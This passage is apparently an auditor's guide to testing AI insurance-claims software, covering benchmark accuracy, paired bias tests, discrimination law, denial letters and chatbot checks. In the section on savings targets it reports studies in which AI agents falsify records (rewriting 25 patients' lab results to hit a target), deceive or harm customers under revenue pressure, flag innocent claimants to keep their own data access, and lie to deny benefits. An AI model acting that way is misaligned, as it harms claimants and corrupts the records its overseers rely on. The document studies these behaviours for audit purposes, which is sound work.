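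All six models were least accurate at judging what happened and what caused the loss, which they got right in 70% to 76% of cases. Deciding whether a pipe broke suddenly or leaked for months is this kind of judgment. Mistakes about eligibility were rarer but more damaging. GPT-5.6-Sol reached the wrong payout decision in 63% of the claims where it misjudged eligibility, compared with 42% of those where it misjudged the event or its cause. Every model's decisions were also least accurate on medical claims, so an auditor should report results for each line of insurance separately.

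### Changing one fact that should change the outcome

An AI can reach the right answer on a single claim for the wrong reason. *InsClaimBench* tests for this by pairing each of 375 base claims with variants that differ in a selected fact, for a total of 3,405 pairs. The expert formulas determine which answers should change and which should stay the same.

The benchmark's worked medical example can serve as the base of a pair. A patient has a bill of 24,000 yuan. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 of it, and other compensation has already paid 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the patient receives 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan. The treatment fell within the waiting period, when the policy normally pays nothing, but an exception covers accidents.

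If the patient had needed the same treatment because of an illness, the accident exception would not apply, and the correct payment would be zero unless another exception applied. The table compares four possible sets of answers.

| Model | Accident: exception applies? Payment | Illness: exception applies? Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, 7,000 | No, 0 | Right throughout |
| B | Yes, 7,000 | Yes, 7,000 | Missed the change |
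| C | Yes, 7,000 | No, 7,000 | Saw the change but paid anyway |
| D | No, 0 | Yes, 7,000 | Changed its answer, but was wrong both times |

Sensitivity is the share of necessary changes that the model makes. Invariance is the share of answers that stay the same when they should. If *z* and *z′* are the correct answers to one question before and after the edit, and *ẑ* and *ẑ′* are the model's answers, then:

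Sensitivity = P(*ẑ′* ≠ *ẑ* | *z′* ≠ *z*)

Invariance = P(*ẑ′* = *ẑ* | *z′* = *z*)

The vertical line means "given that". Model D counts as sensitive because its answer changed, so the team also measured how often both answers were correct.

Payment adjustment failure covers model C's mistake:

Payment adjustment failure = P(*C′* = 0 | *B*, *C* = 1)

Here *C* = 1 means the payment on the base claim was right, and *C′* = 0 means the payment on the variant was wrong. *B* means that at least one rule should have changed and the model judged every changed rule correctly in both files. The correct payment may be the same for both claims, so a model can also fail by changing a payment that should have stayed the same.

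| Measure | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, single rules | 69.66% | 84.80% |
| Sensitivity, three larger judgments | 51.83% | 69.08% |
| Invariance, single rules | 92.86% | 97.35% |
| Invariance, three larger judgments | 83.77% | 93.83% |
| Payment adjustment failure | 8.69% | 18.89% |

The models were much more likely to miss a necessary change than to make an unnecessary one. Invariance and sensitivity need to be reported together, because a model that gave every claim the same answer would have perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Qwen3.5-27B came closest to this, with the highest invariance and the lowest sensitivity on the larger judgments.

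Payment adjustment failure is a poor way to rank models because it excludes wrong payments made when a model doesn't detect the rule change, as with Model B. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the lowest failure rate, but only 1,415 of its pairs qualified, compared with 2,027 for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

Some pairs of claims should produce the same payment for different reasons. If the homeowner with the endorsement had a slow leak instead of a sudden break, she would still receive $8,000, so an AI that ignored the cause would pay both claims correctly. In 27% to 68% of such pairs where both payments were right, models were still wrong about one of the larger judgments that should have changed between the two claims.

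An auditor can build similar pairs from closed claims. Reviewers agree on the original outcome, then change one fact and decide what the new outcome should be. The auditor runs both versions through the same release of the software, away from live claims. The edit has to appear in every document that mentions the fact. If the invoice describes a slow leak but the photographs still show a fresh break, the right response may be to ask for more evidence, and the pair no longer tests what the auditor intended.

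### What the benchmark can't establish about a real insurer

The claim files are synthetic, so they are tidier than real ones, which can have missing pages, contradictory statements and unreadable photographs. The models also received only text. GPT-5.6-Sol both wrote the files and took the test, which could have favored it. To check for this, the team had DeepSeek-V4-pro write another set of cases. Accuracy on payout decisions changed by at most 1.09 percentage points for any model and type of insurance. This largely answers the concern about favoritism, but the second set was also synthetic.

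The 3,780 cases are also not all independent, because each of the 375 base claims has about nine variants. A score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points if all the cases were independent, but about 4.4 points if the answers to each base claim and its variants were always all right or all wrong.

The most serious limitation is that the team put each question to the models separately. A model was given a rule's text when it judged that rule, but not when it made the larger judgments or decided whether to pay, and it was never given its own earlier answers. So a model that judged the changed rules correctly and then got the payment wrong hadn't necessarily failed to follow its own reasoning. An insurer's system might do much better if it supplied the rules throughout and used ordinary code to combine the answers.

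Missing rules may also explain part of the weakness on causation. In the worked medical example, the benchmark's judgment about the event and its cause includes the waiting period, but a model without the rules might reasonably have treated the waiting period as a question of eligibility.

The six models were weaker than the best available in December 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, but an auditor should test the version the insurer uses, which may well be an older, cheaper one.

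Gemini's error rate of about 27% on *InsClaimBench* (100% minus its score of 73.15%) isn't directly comparable with the 7% benchmark that examiners use. Examiners apply that benchmark to a random sample of one insurer's claims, many of them routine, while about nine in ten cases in *InsClaimBench* are variants built to reverse a rule. *InsClaimBench* also counts as errors overpayments and any payment that is off by more than one yuan or 0.01%, whichever is larger. Examiners count files that fail a legal standard, and an insurer that investigated properly and made a reasonable mistake may still meet that standard.

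A real insurer's error rate could be lower because staff catch mistakes, or higher because real evidence is messier. The benchmark is a good guide to what to test, especially causation and calculation, but only re-deciding the insurer's own claims blind can produce a rate that an examiner could compare with 7%.

### Evidence from other tests

Most other insurance benchmarks test knowledge or a single step. *INSEva* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, now old, on 38,704 Chinese insurance questions. Most general-purpose models averaged above 80, but the best score on logical reasoning, which includes applying policy exemptions, was 73.66. *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language Model…* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested eleven models on 14,430 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86 on actuarial questions, while most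 of the others scored below 40. *InsLogicBench*, a 2026 benchmark discussed in *InsClaimBench*, is closer to claims work because models must reason from facts and policy clauses to a verdict.

Models can also fail by deciding claims without the evidence they need. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, wrote 222 cases from South Korea's rules on paying for cancer drugs. A third of the patients were eligible, a third were ineligible, and the remaining cases lacked a fact needed to decide. Six models answered 77.9% to 88.7% of all cases correctly, but recognized only 45% to 70% of those with a missing fact. They usually approved the rest instead of asking for the fact, and filling in missing facts accounted for 83% of all errors.

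Deciding claims without asking for missing documents leads to wrongful approvals, which should worry a regulator less than wrongful denials. But the AI could also hurt a claimant by filling the gap with an assumption against her. An auditor can test for this by removing one necessary document from a file and checking whether the AI asks for it.

Carrying out a whole review is much harder for AI than answering one question. *CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents simulated health insurance software and a handbook of 1,290 documents. In the insurer's part of the test, an agent had to take in a prior authorization request, check the plan's policy, carry the request through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, passed 41.3% of attempts. An attempt passed only if the decision, records and documents were all right, so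 it could fail even if its decision was right.

An agent running GPT-5.5 passed 32% of its attempts, but it passed only 12% of the tasks on all three tries. An auditor who ran each file once could mistake a lucky pass for reliable performance, so test files are worth running at least three times. The agent did far worse when it had to clear 25 requests in one session, passing only 2.7%, so tests should use the same workload as the insurer's live system.

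Upgrading the model doesn't guarantee better results. With the same software around it, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 passed 17.3% of attempts on the insurer's tasks, less than half the rate of Opus 4.6. There were only 25 tasks, so chance could account for some of the gap, but an insurer would be unwise to assume that test results for one model still apply to its successor.

AI is better at arguing for a prior authorization request than at deciding one. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models drafted letters for doctors in 45 scenarios, with average scores above 97%. This is good evidence that AI can write a first draft for doctors, but it doesn't show that the software reviewing those letters makes the right decisions.

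### How accurate people are

An AI's error rate is of little use without the error rate of the people who would otherwise decide the claims, and there is surprisingly little evidence on how often those people are wrong. The four experts in *InsClaimBench* made the right payout decision in 96.79% of cases, almost 17 percentage points better than the best model. Part of that gap arose because the experts had access to the rules and calculation methods throughout the test. On single rules, where the models also had the rule's text, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored slightly higher than the experts.

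The finding that the experts got every rule right in 92.46% of claims deserves some caution, because they also misjudged 6% of rules. For both figures to be correct, all of their mistakes must have been in the other 7.5% of claims, and they must have misjudged most of the rules in those claims. That could happen if they completely misunderstood a few files.

Seo and colleagues found that a nurse who reviews insurance claims agreed with their cancer specialists on 211 of 222 cases (kappa = 0.93). This evidence is indirect because it measures agreement on the reference answers, not how accurately the nurse or the specialists would decide claims at work. *CHI-Bench* has no full human comparison.

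Staff in a busy claims department probably do worse than experts in a study. The *InsClaimBench* experts received the equivalent of 35 days' regular pay. If that means 35 days each, they decided about five claims a day, many of them variants of one another. Federal inspectors judged 13% of Medicare Advantage denials wrong, a figure closer to everyday performance, though it covers only denials and doesn't separate staff errors from software errors.

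An auditor can compare the AI with staff more fairly by including claims that staff handled in the same blind review. The claims have to be of similar difficulty, because insurers often send simple ones to the software. Suppose the AI decides 900 simple claims and 100 complex ones, with error rates of 2% and 20%, while staff decide 100 simple claims and 900 complex ones, with error rates of 1% and 10%. The AI looks more accurate overall, with 38 errors in 1,000 claims against 91 for staff, but its error rate is twice theirs on both kinds of claim.

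## Testing whether irrelevant details change the decision

An AI that reads claims correctly changes its answer when a decisive fact changes, but not when the change is irrelevant to coverage or the loss. The insurer owes the homeowner with the burst pipe $8,000 regardless of her first name or how rudely she writes. An auditor can check this with a paired test, running two versions of a claim that differ in one chosen detail and comparing the results.

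Paired tests take less work than re-deciding claims, because examiners can check whether the two results match without working out the right one. But a program that wrongly denies both versions of a claim will pass, so paired tests can't replace blind review.

Four kinds of change are worth testing. Some have exceptions, which the auditor should list before running anything.

| Change | Example | When the detail can matter |
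|---|---|---|
| Signs of race, sex, age, disability or language | A different first name; a note that an interpreter joined the call | Some clinical guidelines depend on age or sex |
| Tone, or use of a lawyer | An angry cover letter; a law firm's letterhead | A lawyer may add evidence or change whom the insurer must contact |
| None | The same file, run again | Never |
| Instructions about money | A savings target in the AI's prompt | Never, for what the policy owes |

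### Running the same file twice

The first step is to run the same claim several times, to measure how much the AI's answers vary by chance. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through an AI agent that triages patients, orders tests and prescribes drugs. Although nothing changed between runs, two runs of the same case disagreed about an action in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for urging caution with controlled substances (17.9%), for which the agent had no written criteria. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither vendor nor model size predicted it.

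All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action. In claims handling, the claims with inconsistent decisions would probably be the borderline ones. If the AI approves a homeowner's claim in six runs out of ten, her payment depends partly on luck, which is a fault even if the AI treats every group alike.

The auditor should test the settings the insurer uses for live claims, even if the insurer sets the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. That setting eliminated disagreement among a model's own answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. But the answers from a model they reached through an outside company's service still disagreed with each other in 2.3% of comparisons.

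Chance variation also makes a simple count of changed decisions misleading. Suppose the AI denies a claim with probability *p* under one name and *q* under another. Then:

Chance that one run under each name disagrees = average of the two repeat-run rates + (*q* − *p*)²

If the probability of denial is 10% under the first name (*p*) and 20% under the second (*q*), two runs under the first name disagree 18% of the time, and two under the second disagree 32% of the time, for an average of 25%. A run under the first name and a run under the second disagree 26% of the time, so doubling the risk of denial raises the disagreement rate by only one percentage point above that average. The auditor therefore needs to record the direction of each change as well as count the changes.

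### Building and running the pairs

The auditor starts with closed claims and changes the chosen detail everywhere it appears, including invoices and email addresses. A home address is a poor signal of race because repair costs also vary by place. Names work better, but each one also suggests an age or social class, so the auditor needs several for each group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 40 names, five for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, on job applications, credit files and emergency room cases.

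A computer should then compare the two versions, including the full prompts, to confirm that nothing else differs. Even careful researchers miss such differences. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, applications with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale when the instructions changed. But the groups contained different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when the comparison used only applications common to both. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to disregard two apparent effects in a pilot because one version of a prompt contained extra wording.

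The auditor should also randomize which version runs first and run the two close together, so that an unannounced vendor update can't affect only one group. If the software ranks claims, for example to choose which ones to investigate, the auditor should also shuffle their positions in the list. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

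The versions should run in separate sessions, mixed in with ordinary claims. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one application under four names side by side, the models rated all four the same every time. When they asked what such a request was for, 89% of the models' answers described it as a fairness or bias test.

The sample also needs claims where the right decision is unclear. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, collected 19,800 outputs from 11 models and found that bias appeared mainly when the severity of the incident was ambiguous and largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. A biased claims model could likewise pass a test of only obvious approvals and denials.

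For each pair, the auditor compares four results:

- whether the AI denied the claim
- how much it offered
- how much scrutiny it applied, such as a fraud score, a request for documents or a referral to an investigator
- how much delay would follow

Software may answer both versions of a claim in seconds, so the auditor estimates delay from the steps that follow each answer. If a referral usually adds three weeks, the auditor counts a version that triggers one as delayed by three weeks. For dollar amounts, the auditor needs the average difference within pairs, because a count of denials would miss a program that took $50 off every offer to one group.

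Finally, the auditor should plant a known bias in a copy of the system and check that the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran's test measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A clean result from that test would therefore be weak evidence that biases that small are absent.

### An example with 400 pairs

Suppose an auditor makes two versions of each of 400 homeowners claims, one with a name common among Black Americans and the other with a name common among white Americans.

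| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision on both versions | 376 |
| Denied only under the Black name | 18 |
| Denied only under the white name | 6 |

The exact McNemar test sets aside the 376 matching pairs. If the name had no effect, each of the other 24 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often 24 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6:

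*p* = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] ÷ 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 ÷ 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2.3% of the time. This is good evidence that this version of the AI denies these claims more often under the Black names. The net difference is 12 denials in 400 pairs, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

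The result would still be valid even if identical reruns also disagreed 6% of the time, because random variation could explain the 24 changed decisions but not why three-quarters of them went against one group.

The result doesn't prove that anyone intended to discriminate, that the same gap exists among real claimants, or that other names would produce it. It also doesn't show which of the changed decisions were wrong. The evidence is weaker if this was one of eight comparisons the auditor ran. A simple correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by eight, to about 0.006, and the p-value of 0.023 is above that. The auditor should name the main comparison in advance or repeat a surprising result on new claims.

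The insurer also couldn't fairly call a result proof of equal treatment just because it isn't statistically significant. With a split of 15 to 9, *p* is 0.31, but the confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.9 to 3.9 points.

### What experiments on language models have found

Medical experiments have found that irrelevant details can have large effects. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models more often directed patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. If a model used in prior authorization had the same income bias, it might find a scan necessary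 for a rich patient but not for a poor one with the same clinical facts.

Vohra and Ravikiran's newer experiment found little evidence of differences between groups. They sent 40,726 requests to five 2026 models, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Newer models may be fairer, but the change in results could also come from the method, since a name is a weaker signal than an explicit label. They also couldn't rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

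Earlier models did react to explicit labels. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers up or down by an average of 3.85 logits, enough to move a 50% chance of approval to about 98% or 2%. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favored younger people, women and African Americans in yes-or-no decisions. Since bias can favor a minority group, an auditor should test for differences in both directions.

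Language also changes the results. Guey and colleagues found much more gender bias in Mandarin and more race bias in English, so an insurer that takes claims in Spanish needs a separate test in Spanish.

There is less evidence on whether a claimant's tone or use of a lawyer changes the decision. The closest evidence comes from accounting. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested whether AI agents would change an estimate when an audit partner or a client's finance chief challenged it. When the challenger offered no inducement, the agents yielded in 194 of 1,484 trials (13%). An AI claims agent that yielded as often might pay more to claimants who argue or have lawyers argue for them.

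None of these experiments used an insurer's real claim files, so they can't establish how often claims software discriminates, but they give auditors good reason to check for discrimination.

### Testing the effect of savings targets

An insurer's instructions can contain goals as well as policy terms. A prompt might tell the AI to control costs, or managers might judge it by how much fraud it flags. naviHealth's target of keeping stays within 1% of a prediction put similar pressure on people.

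To test whether mentions of cost affect decisions, the auditor runs the same files under three sets of instructions: the insurer's live ones, a copy with every mention of cost removed, and a copy with an explicit target added, such as a 12% denial rate. If the first two give different results, the cost language in the live instructions is already affecting claimants. If only the third differs, the live instructions may be harmless, but a manager could change the decisions by adding one sentence. The McNemar test works here too, comparing decisions under two sets of instructions instead of two names.

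Cost is not a major obstacle to such testing. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how profit mandates affect language models, puts the cost of repeating its 3,600 trials at about $123.

Commercial instructions have led some models to harm customers. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had eight models act as sales assistants in 32 scenarios, each at five levels of pressure, from a neutral prompt to one stating that revenue was the only metric. Under the most extreme prompt, the share of scenarios in which a model actively harmed or deceived the customer ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 41% for Grok 4.1. Models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which could have biased the results in its favor, but its scores agreed closely with those of human annotators.

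Agents may also falsify records to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks with performance targets. One agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30, so it rewrote the lab results of 25 others. Rates of serious misconduct ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

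Li and colleagues worded each task in two ways, either ordering the agent to meet the target or only mentioning it. In 50 cases a model misbehaved only under the order, and in 30 it misbehaved only under the softer wording. An auditor who tests only orders could miss cases like those 30. The misbehavior rate also rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, which is another reason to retest after an upgrade.

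Two experiments come closer to claims handling. The first, *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios, five of them about an agent that reviews claims for a fictional insurer. In one of those five, the agent may lose access to old claims data, and its performance measure counts fraud caught but not honest claimants flagged. It can therefore protect its access by flagging innocent people. Across all seven industries tested, two Gemini models misbehaved most and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did, but this ranking is only a rough guide to how the models would behave in claims work.

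*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) has the better design for an auditor to copy. It covers eight kinds of customer service, including health insurance claims. The model first judges, with no business incentive, whether the customer is entitled to the benefit. The test adds a company goal favoring refusal only to cases the model judged correctly, so ignorance can't explain a false denial. A control version has no such goal. Of the 18 models, some rarely lied under the incentive alone, while others lied in several of the eight areas. Each area has only 14 cases, so even this experiment offers little evidence about health insurance claims.

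Incentives don't always have the expected effect. In the accounting experiment, the agents yielded in 52 trials when the challenger hinted at a promotion or a job, compared with 194 without the hint. The drop was significant only for hints from the audit partner, because the agents seldom yielded to the finance chief anyway. An auditor therefore can't assume that a savings target in the prompt changes decisions.

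### Comparing outcomes on real claims

Paired tests can miss bias that enters through details nobody thought to change, such as a neighborhood or a style of writing, so the auditor should also compare what happened to different groups of real claimants.

Insurers often don't record race. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address:

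P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose the country has five white residents for every Black resident, and 40% of the Black and white residents with a certain surname are Black. For a person with that surname, the method estimates a 77% chance of being Black in an area with equal numbers of Black and white residents, and a 14% chance in an area with 20 white residents for every Black resident.

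The method therefore tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas. It also does poorly with multiracial people and people who took a spouse's surname. Auditors should use the probabilities as weights rather than assign each person to the most likely group.

Random misclassification of race usually makes a gap in denial rates look smaller. Suppose the true denial rates are 12% for Black claimants and 8% for white claimants. If 20% of the people classified as Black are white, and 10% of those classified as white are Black, the measured rates are 11.2% and 8.4%, a gap of 2.8 percentage points instead of 4. But the method can also exaggerate a gap, because it uses addresses. If an insurer treats everyone in a mostly Black area worse, denials of white residents there will be partly counted as denials of Black claimants.

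Even perfect data on race wouldn't remove the problem of different losses. In this invented example, the insurer treats both groups identically:

| Cause of damage | Denial rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden break | 5% | 800 claims, 40 denials | 900 claims, 45 denials |
| Slow leak | 60% | 200 claims, 120 denials | 100 claims, 60 denials |
| All claims | | 16% denied | 10.5% denied |

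Comparing claims with the same cause correctly removes the gap. But if the AI assigned the cause and mislabeled Group A's breaks as leaks more often, the same comparison would hide the discrimination. The auditor should use the cause that blind reviewers found, then compare how often the AI wrongly denied claims from each group.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), published by a company that sells prior authorization software, compares the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real cases. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. Its error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. Using type of insurance as a proxy for income, the rate was 5.9% for low-income patients and 5.7% for high-income patients.

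That is useful evidence from real cases, but it is weaker than it looks. Records gave the patient's race in only 920 cases, too few for a firm conclusion. The company treated any gap under five percentage points as unimportant. That threshold is generous when the error rate is about 6%, because a group with a 10% rate could pass. The company also counted wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals together, so two groups could have equal error rates even if one received all the wrong approvals and the other all the delays from unnecessary referrals. Auditors should report the two types of error separately.

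### Which discrimination laws reach claims

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, the theory that survives in *Huskey*, can be unlawful without intent. A paired test that changes only a name bears most directly on disparate treatment, though a court may still ask what the insurer knew or intended. Comparing real outcomes is a better test for disparate impact. Much insurance discrimination law concerns who can buy a policy and the price, so the auditor has to check whether a rule also covers claims.

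| Rule | Does it cover claims? | Does it reach unintended impact? |
|---|---|---|
| California claims regulations | Yes | Unclear |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Private auto and health, if the insurer uses external consumer data | Yes, under the statute behind it |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) | No, only underwriting and pricing | Not for claims |
| Federal Fair Housing Act | Homeowners, at least in some courts | Yes |
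| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Health insurers that receive federal funds | Disputed |

California has the most direct rule. Its regulations forbid insurers to discriminate in settling claims on grounds that include race, gender, income, language and disability, and Lloyd's (2005) recorded that age was added. *Section 2560.3* of the California Code of Regulations also bars insurers from reducing benefits because of sex, marital status or sexual orientation. The state's insurance department has reserved the right to examine claims algorithms and models, according to Carlton Fields' *California Throws Shade at Insurance Industry’s Use of Big Data and Algorithms*.

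The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to "any insurance practice", which under state law includes claims management. Since July 2026, private auto and health insurers have had to be ready to show regulators how they look for racial discrimination and correct it. But the regulation covers only external consumer data (such as credit scores, location and driving data) and the models that use it. For health insurers, medical records don't count as external data, so the regulation doesn't cover a model that reads only a patient's chart. It also doesn't cover homeowners insurance, so it wouldn't require a Colorado insurer to test the software that decides a burst pipe claim.

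## Testing what claimants are told and the reasons given

An insurer can make a correct and unbiased decision and still give the claimant a false explanation for it. Insurers tell people about their claims through denial letters, status messages, chatbots and voice agents, and a language model can generate the wording for all four. An auditor should check these communications for five failures.

| Failure | Example from the burst pipe claim |
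|---|---|
| Inventing or misquoting a policy term | Letter cites an exclusion for all plumbing leaks that the policy doesn't contain |
| Omitting a benefit or appeal right | Chatbot never mentions the endorsement for hidden leaks |
| Giving a wrong deadline | Status message allows 10 days to send an invoice when the policy allows 60 |
| Discouraging a valid claim | Voice agent says that claims like hers seldom succeed |
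| Giving a reason that did not drive the decision | Letter blames a slow leak, but a fraud score caused the denial |

The auditor can catch the first four mostly by comparing the wording with documents. Catching the fifth requires an experiment, because a false reason can read exactly like a true one.

### Checking a letter statement by statement

Unfair claims practices law requires an accurate explanation of a denial, so every statement in the denial letter needs a source. The auditor splits the letter into single statements and labels each as being about the facts, the policy or the law. The auditor then traces facts to the claim file, policy terms to the policy in force on the day of the loss, and legal rights to the statute or regulation. Before reading the letter, the auditor also lists what it had to include, because checking only the statements in the letter won't reveal omissions.

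Suppose the homeowner lives in California, her supply line really had dripped for months, and she had no endorsement. The insurer sends her this invented letter:

> You reported water damage in your kitchen on March 1. Our inspector visited on March 12. The supply line had leaked for several months. Your policy excludes all water damage from plumbing. We are therefore denying your claim. You may ask us to reconsider within 60 days.

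| Statement | Kind | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reported the damage on March 1 | Fact | Claim file | Supported |
| An inspector visited on March 12 | Fact | Claim file | Unsupported: no record of a visit |
| The line had leaked for months | Fact | Plumber's invoice, photographs | Supported |
| The policy excludes all water damage from plumbing | Policy | Policy in force | False: it covers sudden breaks |
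| She has 60 days to ask for reconsideration | Policy | Insurer's written procedure | Supported |
| She can ask the state insurance department to review the denial | Law | State regulation | Missing |

The denial is correct, but the letter has three faults, and the auditor counts each kind separately. An unsupported statement may still be true, so the auditor asks the insurer for proof of the visit before calling it false. The false statement could cost the homeowner more than this claim was worth, because she may not report a pipe that bursts next year.

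The counts also need different denominators. The letter makes five statements apart from the decision itself, so the one unsupported statement and the one false statement are each counted out of five. Missing statements are counted out of those the letter had to include. A letter that said only "we cannot pay your claim" would contain nothing false but would omit nearly everything the law requires. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule for open questions in *INSEva*, which required an answer to cover the reference answer as fully as possible and invent nothing.

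Policy terms invented by an AI model can look familiar. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), an AI grader checked whether models had invented products that a fictional insurer didn't sell, and all the invented products were common elsewhere in the industry. An experienced adjuster could easily accept a standard exclusion from memory even if the claimant's policy doesn't contain it, so reviewers should find the exact wording there.

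Software can do some of the tracing. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, translated the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance program, into formal logic and tested notices against them. One notice ended a person's benefits because of excess income. The file showed $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082, so it supported the stated reason. The software was correct about 98% of the time on 50 cases and an altered copy of each. But the researchers made the altered copies by reversing the decision and keeping the reason, so that excess income seemed to justify an approval, and an insurer's faulty letters will rarely contain such an obvious contradiction.

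Status messages are short enough for a computer to compare with the claim system. If a message tells the homeowner she has nothing left to do while the system shows that the insurer is still waiting for her invoice, the message is false and her claim may stall.

### Testing a chatbot or voice agent

To test conversations, the auditor writes scripts for invented claimants whose coverage is already known. The auditor also has to define failure before the first run, or reviewers will be tempted to excuse a vague answer that sounds kind. For example, an invented claimant might have a homeowner's policy that covers sudden breaks and an endorsement that covers hidden leaks.

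| What she asks | Right answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the policy covers the damage | It covers sudden breaks, and hidden leaks up to $10,000; an adjuster will determine the cause | Says it excludes the damage, or never mentions the endorsement |
| How long she has to send proof | 60 days from the insurer's request | Gives any other period |
| Whether a claim is worthwhile | Explains the $1,000 deductible and how to file | Advises against filing or predicts a denial |
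| What she can do if the insurer refuses | Ask for reconsideration or contact the state insurance department | Omits either, or calls the decision final |

Each claimant asks these questions in three ways, while the facts and the right answers stay the same. The plain version uses the policy's own words. In the confused version, the claimant calls the endorsement "the extra water thing" and mixes up the date of the leak with the date she found it. In the distressed version, the ceiling has come down, her children are sleeping at a relative's house, and she asks the question in the middle of a long message.

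The test conversation needs several turns because some faults appear only late. The homeowner might first mention a leak and explain two messages later that the pipe burst overnight. The chatbot should then correct any earlier answer that no longer fits. She might also say she supposes she isn't covered, to test whether the chatbot simply agrees.

The scripts should include people without coverage, since a chatbot that told everyone they were covered would otherwise pass. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) has a good design to copy. It asks two questions about each of 50 US government benefits, one from a person who qualifies and one from a person who doesn't. Its main finding is that models give different facts to people who write differently, which is a good reason to vary the wording too. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) asked seven models whether a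 simplified hospital policy covered nine claims. Nine questions about one contract are far too few to estimate an error rate, and there is even less public evidence on insurers' own chatbots.

Discouragement is the hardest failure to define because a claim could raise the homeowner's premium, and she may want to know that. A workable rule is that the chatbot may answer if she asks about premiums, but fails if it raises the subject unprompted or doesn't also tell her that the policy covers the loss.

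A voice agent can mishear callers. The auditor should call it over an ordinary phone line, with background noise and different accents, and compare the recording with the insurer's transcript. If the agent said "fifteen days" and the transcript has "fifty", an auditor who read only the transcript would miss the error.

Ten runs of one script show how consistent the answers are, but they don't represent ten different claimants. The auditor uses scripts to find faults, but needs a random sample of actual conversations to estimate how often real customers receive false answers. That sample should have a separate stratum for people who asked about coverage and never filed a claim.

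### Rulings that hold companies to their chatbots' statements

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but a page it linked to said the airline did not grant the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and that he could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments, saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

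A German appeals court in Hamm went further in May 2026, ruling that the answers of a cosmetic treatment company's chatbot were the company's own commercial acts even if the chatbot worked autonomously. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the chatbot had falsely said that the company's two managing doctors were specialists, a claim that appeared nowhere in the company's own text. After someone complained, the company stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which the court took as evidence that the company had been in control all along. The court also rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes.

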